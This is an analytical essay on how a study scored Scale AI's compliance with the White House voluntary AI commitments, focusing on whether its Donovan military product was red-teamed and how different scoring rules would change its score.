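Scale AI's case is strongest here, supported by its published testing method, its experiment on GPT-4, the DEF CON platform and its research lab. Wang and colleagues credited the WMDP benchmark under the seventh commitment, so it doesn't count toward the red-teaming score.

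If the study had included a fourth red-teaming indicator for research, Scale AI would probably have scored two out of four, or one out of four without the DEF CON point. Its rank might not have improved much, because at least ten other signatories received the study's point for safety research, and some of them could presumably have earned the red-teaming research point too.

### Whether the pledge covers Donovan

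Donovan fits poorly under the detailed provisions because they concern new models, which Scale AI generally doesn't build. Supplying a platform to soldiers and intelligence analysts also probably isn't a "public release".

The headline promise covers systems as well as models and has none of these limits. Scale AI sells Donovan for work in which a wrong answer could get people killed, so it would be strange if a promise to red-team for national security concerns did not cover it.

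This affects the three indicators differently. The headline promise covers both internal and external red-teaming, so it is fair to ask about both for Donovan. The five risk areas are listed in the detailed regime. If that regime doesn't cover Donovan, Scale AI never promised to give all five significant attention when testing it. It would then be fairest to drop the coverage indicator and score Scale AI out of two. The company would get one with the DEF CON point and zero without it.

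The study usually gives a default point when an indicator doesn't apply. That would work badly here, because Scale AI would get credit for covering every risk without having described a test for any of them.

Scale AI could also appeal to the sentence about roles in the introduction to the September document. But the introduction doesn't list the roles or say which duties go with each. Scale AI also has at least two roles, since it tests other companies' models and supplies its own finished product, Donovan. It is reasonable to expect less of Scale AI as a tester than of OpenAI as a developer, but that is no reason to expect less of Scale AI as a supplier.

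### What the silence about Donovan proves

Scale AI may have tested Donovan thoroughly without disclosing it. It employs red-teamers and has a commercial reason not to sell the military a product that fails. Its customers may also have run their own tests. Secrecy rules or contracts could prevent Scale AI from describing the results.

The pledge makes some allowance for this. It refers to contractual obligations, and its sixth commitment covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

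Even so, Scale AI could have published a page stating whether its staff had red-teamed Donovan, whether outside experts had, and which risk areas they had covered, without revealing its findings. If a contract forbade even that, Scale AI could have said that it was unable to comment. It already gives clients full reports on their models, so a one-page summary about its own product should not be difficult.

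Other signatories have published more about how they kept their promises. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments. They name seven more companies that had discussed their conduct in relation to the pledge: Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They do not name Scale AI, which had published a statement on the day it signed, too early to report what it had done to keep the pledge.

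Such accounts don't prove that a company kept its pledge, but outsiders can check them if they are specific. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers disagreed because they were looking for information beyond what was already public.

The researchers could also have asked the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, combines public documents with a survey for its own scorecard. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies in the latest scorecard completed the survey. In a survey, a company can describe testing it has never written about. But some companies don't answer, and outsiders can't easily verify the answers of those that do.

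In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had kept the commitments, and six replied. Scale AI was not among the seven because it signed in the second round. Wang and colleagues describe no step in which companies could comment on or correct their scores. This probably matters little for most signatories, because they had published plenty for the researchers to judge. But emailing Scale AI to ask whether anyone had red-teamed Donovan might have been more informative than searching its website again. Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the study.

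### How the study treated similar cases

Wang and colleagues faced a similar question when they scored the protection of model weights. IBM sells security services to clients, but it got zero on all three indicators because it had not clearly disclosed that it used the same protections for its own Granite models. Nvidia got zero on two indicators for the same reason, and Salesforce got zero on one, insider threat detection, which means watching for staff who might steal or leak sensitive material. The researchers were therefore consistent in not counting Scale AI's client testing as internal red-teaming.

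The comparison is imperfect because the commitment on model weights is clearer about ownership. Signatories promise to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business", while the red-teaming commitment has no equally clear wording about whose models it covers.

Work for customers did count elsewhere in the study. Microsoft received points for advancing safety research and privacy because it had released tools for both through Azure, its cloud service. This makes sense, since a tool that customers use can advance safety or privacy well beyond the company that made it. By the same logic, Scale AI's published methods should count towards the promise to advance red-teaming research, but they wouldn't show that it had tested Donovan.

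The researchers gave Palantir three default points for protecting model weights and Scale AI none. This difference is harder to defend, because nothing in the study suggests that Scale AI develops frontier models any more than Palantir does. The researchers also use protecting model weights as their example of a commitment that makes little sense for companies that mostly don't build models.

In the study's tables of reasons, Palantir has 14 points overall and Scale AI has 11. The whole difference comes from the default points, which Palantir received and Scale AI did not. With them, Scale AI would also have 14 points, or 46.7%.

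However, consistent treatment would not raise Scale AI's red-teaming score, because Palantir got no default points for red-teaming and scored zero on all three indicators. This is reasonable, since a company with no model weights to protect may still sell a system that needs testing. Scale AI's Donovan could give a dangerous answer no matter who trained its underlying model.

### Commitments tailored to a company's role

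Wang and colleagues think the White House should not have asked essentially the same things of 16 such different companies. They recommend tailoring future commitments to individual companies or to roles in the AI supply chain, such as training models or selling products built on them, and making clear which companies have which role. As an example, they cite a set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House secured in 2024, which gives Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they operate different platforms.

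Scale AI is an example of why a single role per company would not be enough. If the government classed it only as an evaluator, the commitments would not cover Donovan, and if only as a product supplier, they would leave out its work for clients, which may affect far more people. Wang and colleagues allow for this by suggesting company-specific commitments for businesses that "operate across several levels of the supply chain".

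A commitment written for Scale AI might require it to red-team Donovan and publish a summary. It might also require the company, as an evaluator, to publish its methods, disclose its financial ties to the developers whose models it tests, and say what it does when a client ignores a serious finding.

Tailoring would give each company an incentive to negotiate easy terms for itself and make it harder for outsiders to compare companies. The researchers also suggest that commitments specify what evidence is sufficient, and that companies publish a report on their actions six months after signing. These changes would help with or without tailoring. Scale AI's report would have been due in March 2024, and a paragraph in it about Donovan could have settled most of this dispute.

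### The score under different rules

Scale AI's red-teaming score ranges from zero to 100%, depending on whose models count toward the pledge. The overall scores below start from 11 points, the better-supported total.

| Rule | Red-teaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 of 3 (33%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Only tests of Scale AI's own systems count, so the DEF CON point goes | 0 of 3 (0%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
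| The DEF CON point stays and client testing counts as internal red-teaming | 2 of 3 (67%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Client testing also counts for coverage of risks | 3 of 3 (100%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |

Full marks would be hard to justify even if client testing counted. Scale AI's published experiment on GPT-4 concerned malware, which belongs to only one of the five risk areas. A list of risks it offers to test for does not show which tests it has run. A score of two out of three would be easier to defend, but it would still depend heavily on Scale AI's own descriptions of work that outsiders can't inspect.

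Scale AI's published score of one doesn't follow from any consistent rule. It should be zero if only a company's own systems count, and probably at least two if other companies' models count too.

The pledge is better read as covering only a company's own systems, so zero is the best-supported score for red-teaming. The choice of reading affects Scale AI's overall score much less. Even with full marks for red-teaming, the company would score 43.3% overall, still behind Nvidia and Salesforce at 50%.

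### Inability, hypocrisy or non-disclosure

The study provides no evidence that Scale AI is bad at the red-teaming it sells, despite the company's low score. The researchers didn't assess the quality of Scale AI's testing, and they accepted that developers use it before releasing models. The company's published experiments have flaws, but they show that its staff can find weaknesses in leading models.

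Scale AI would be hypocritical if it sold testing to others as essential but neglected to test its own product. To support that charge, a critic would need evidence that Scale AI released Donovan without adequate red-teaming, such as an internal document or a former employee's account. A study based on companies' own disclosures could not have found such evidence.

The evidence supports the charge that Scale AI failed to disclose safety information, at least up to the end of 2024. It is less clear that this broke the pledge, because Donovan may not be a release that required a transparency report. Scale AI could have technically complied while telling the public almost nothing about the safety of its flagship product.

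This silence should matter little to Scale AI's clients, who can judge the work directly because they receive the testers' conversations with their models and can repeat the attacks. The public has no such access. When Scale AI publishes a ranking of models but keeps the test questions private, readers have to trust that it ran the test properly and reported the results fairly. If the company were open about Donovan, they would have some evidence of how it handles unwelcome findings about a product it wants to sell.

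That evidence would be modest, since a company can be discreet about a military product and still be honest about a client's chatbot. Scale AI's financial ties to the developers whose models it tests are a more direct reason for caution. Still, Scale AI signed a statement that robust red-teaming is essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". Private testing may make Donovan safer, but it can't give the public confidence if the public doesn't know about it.
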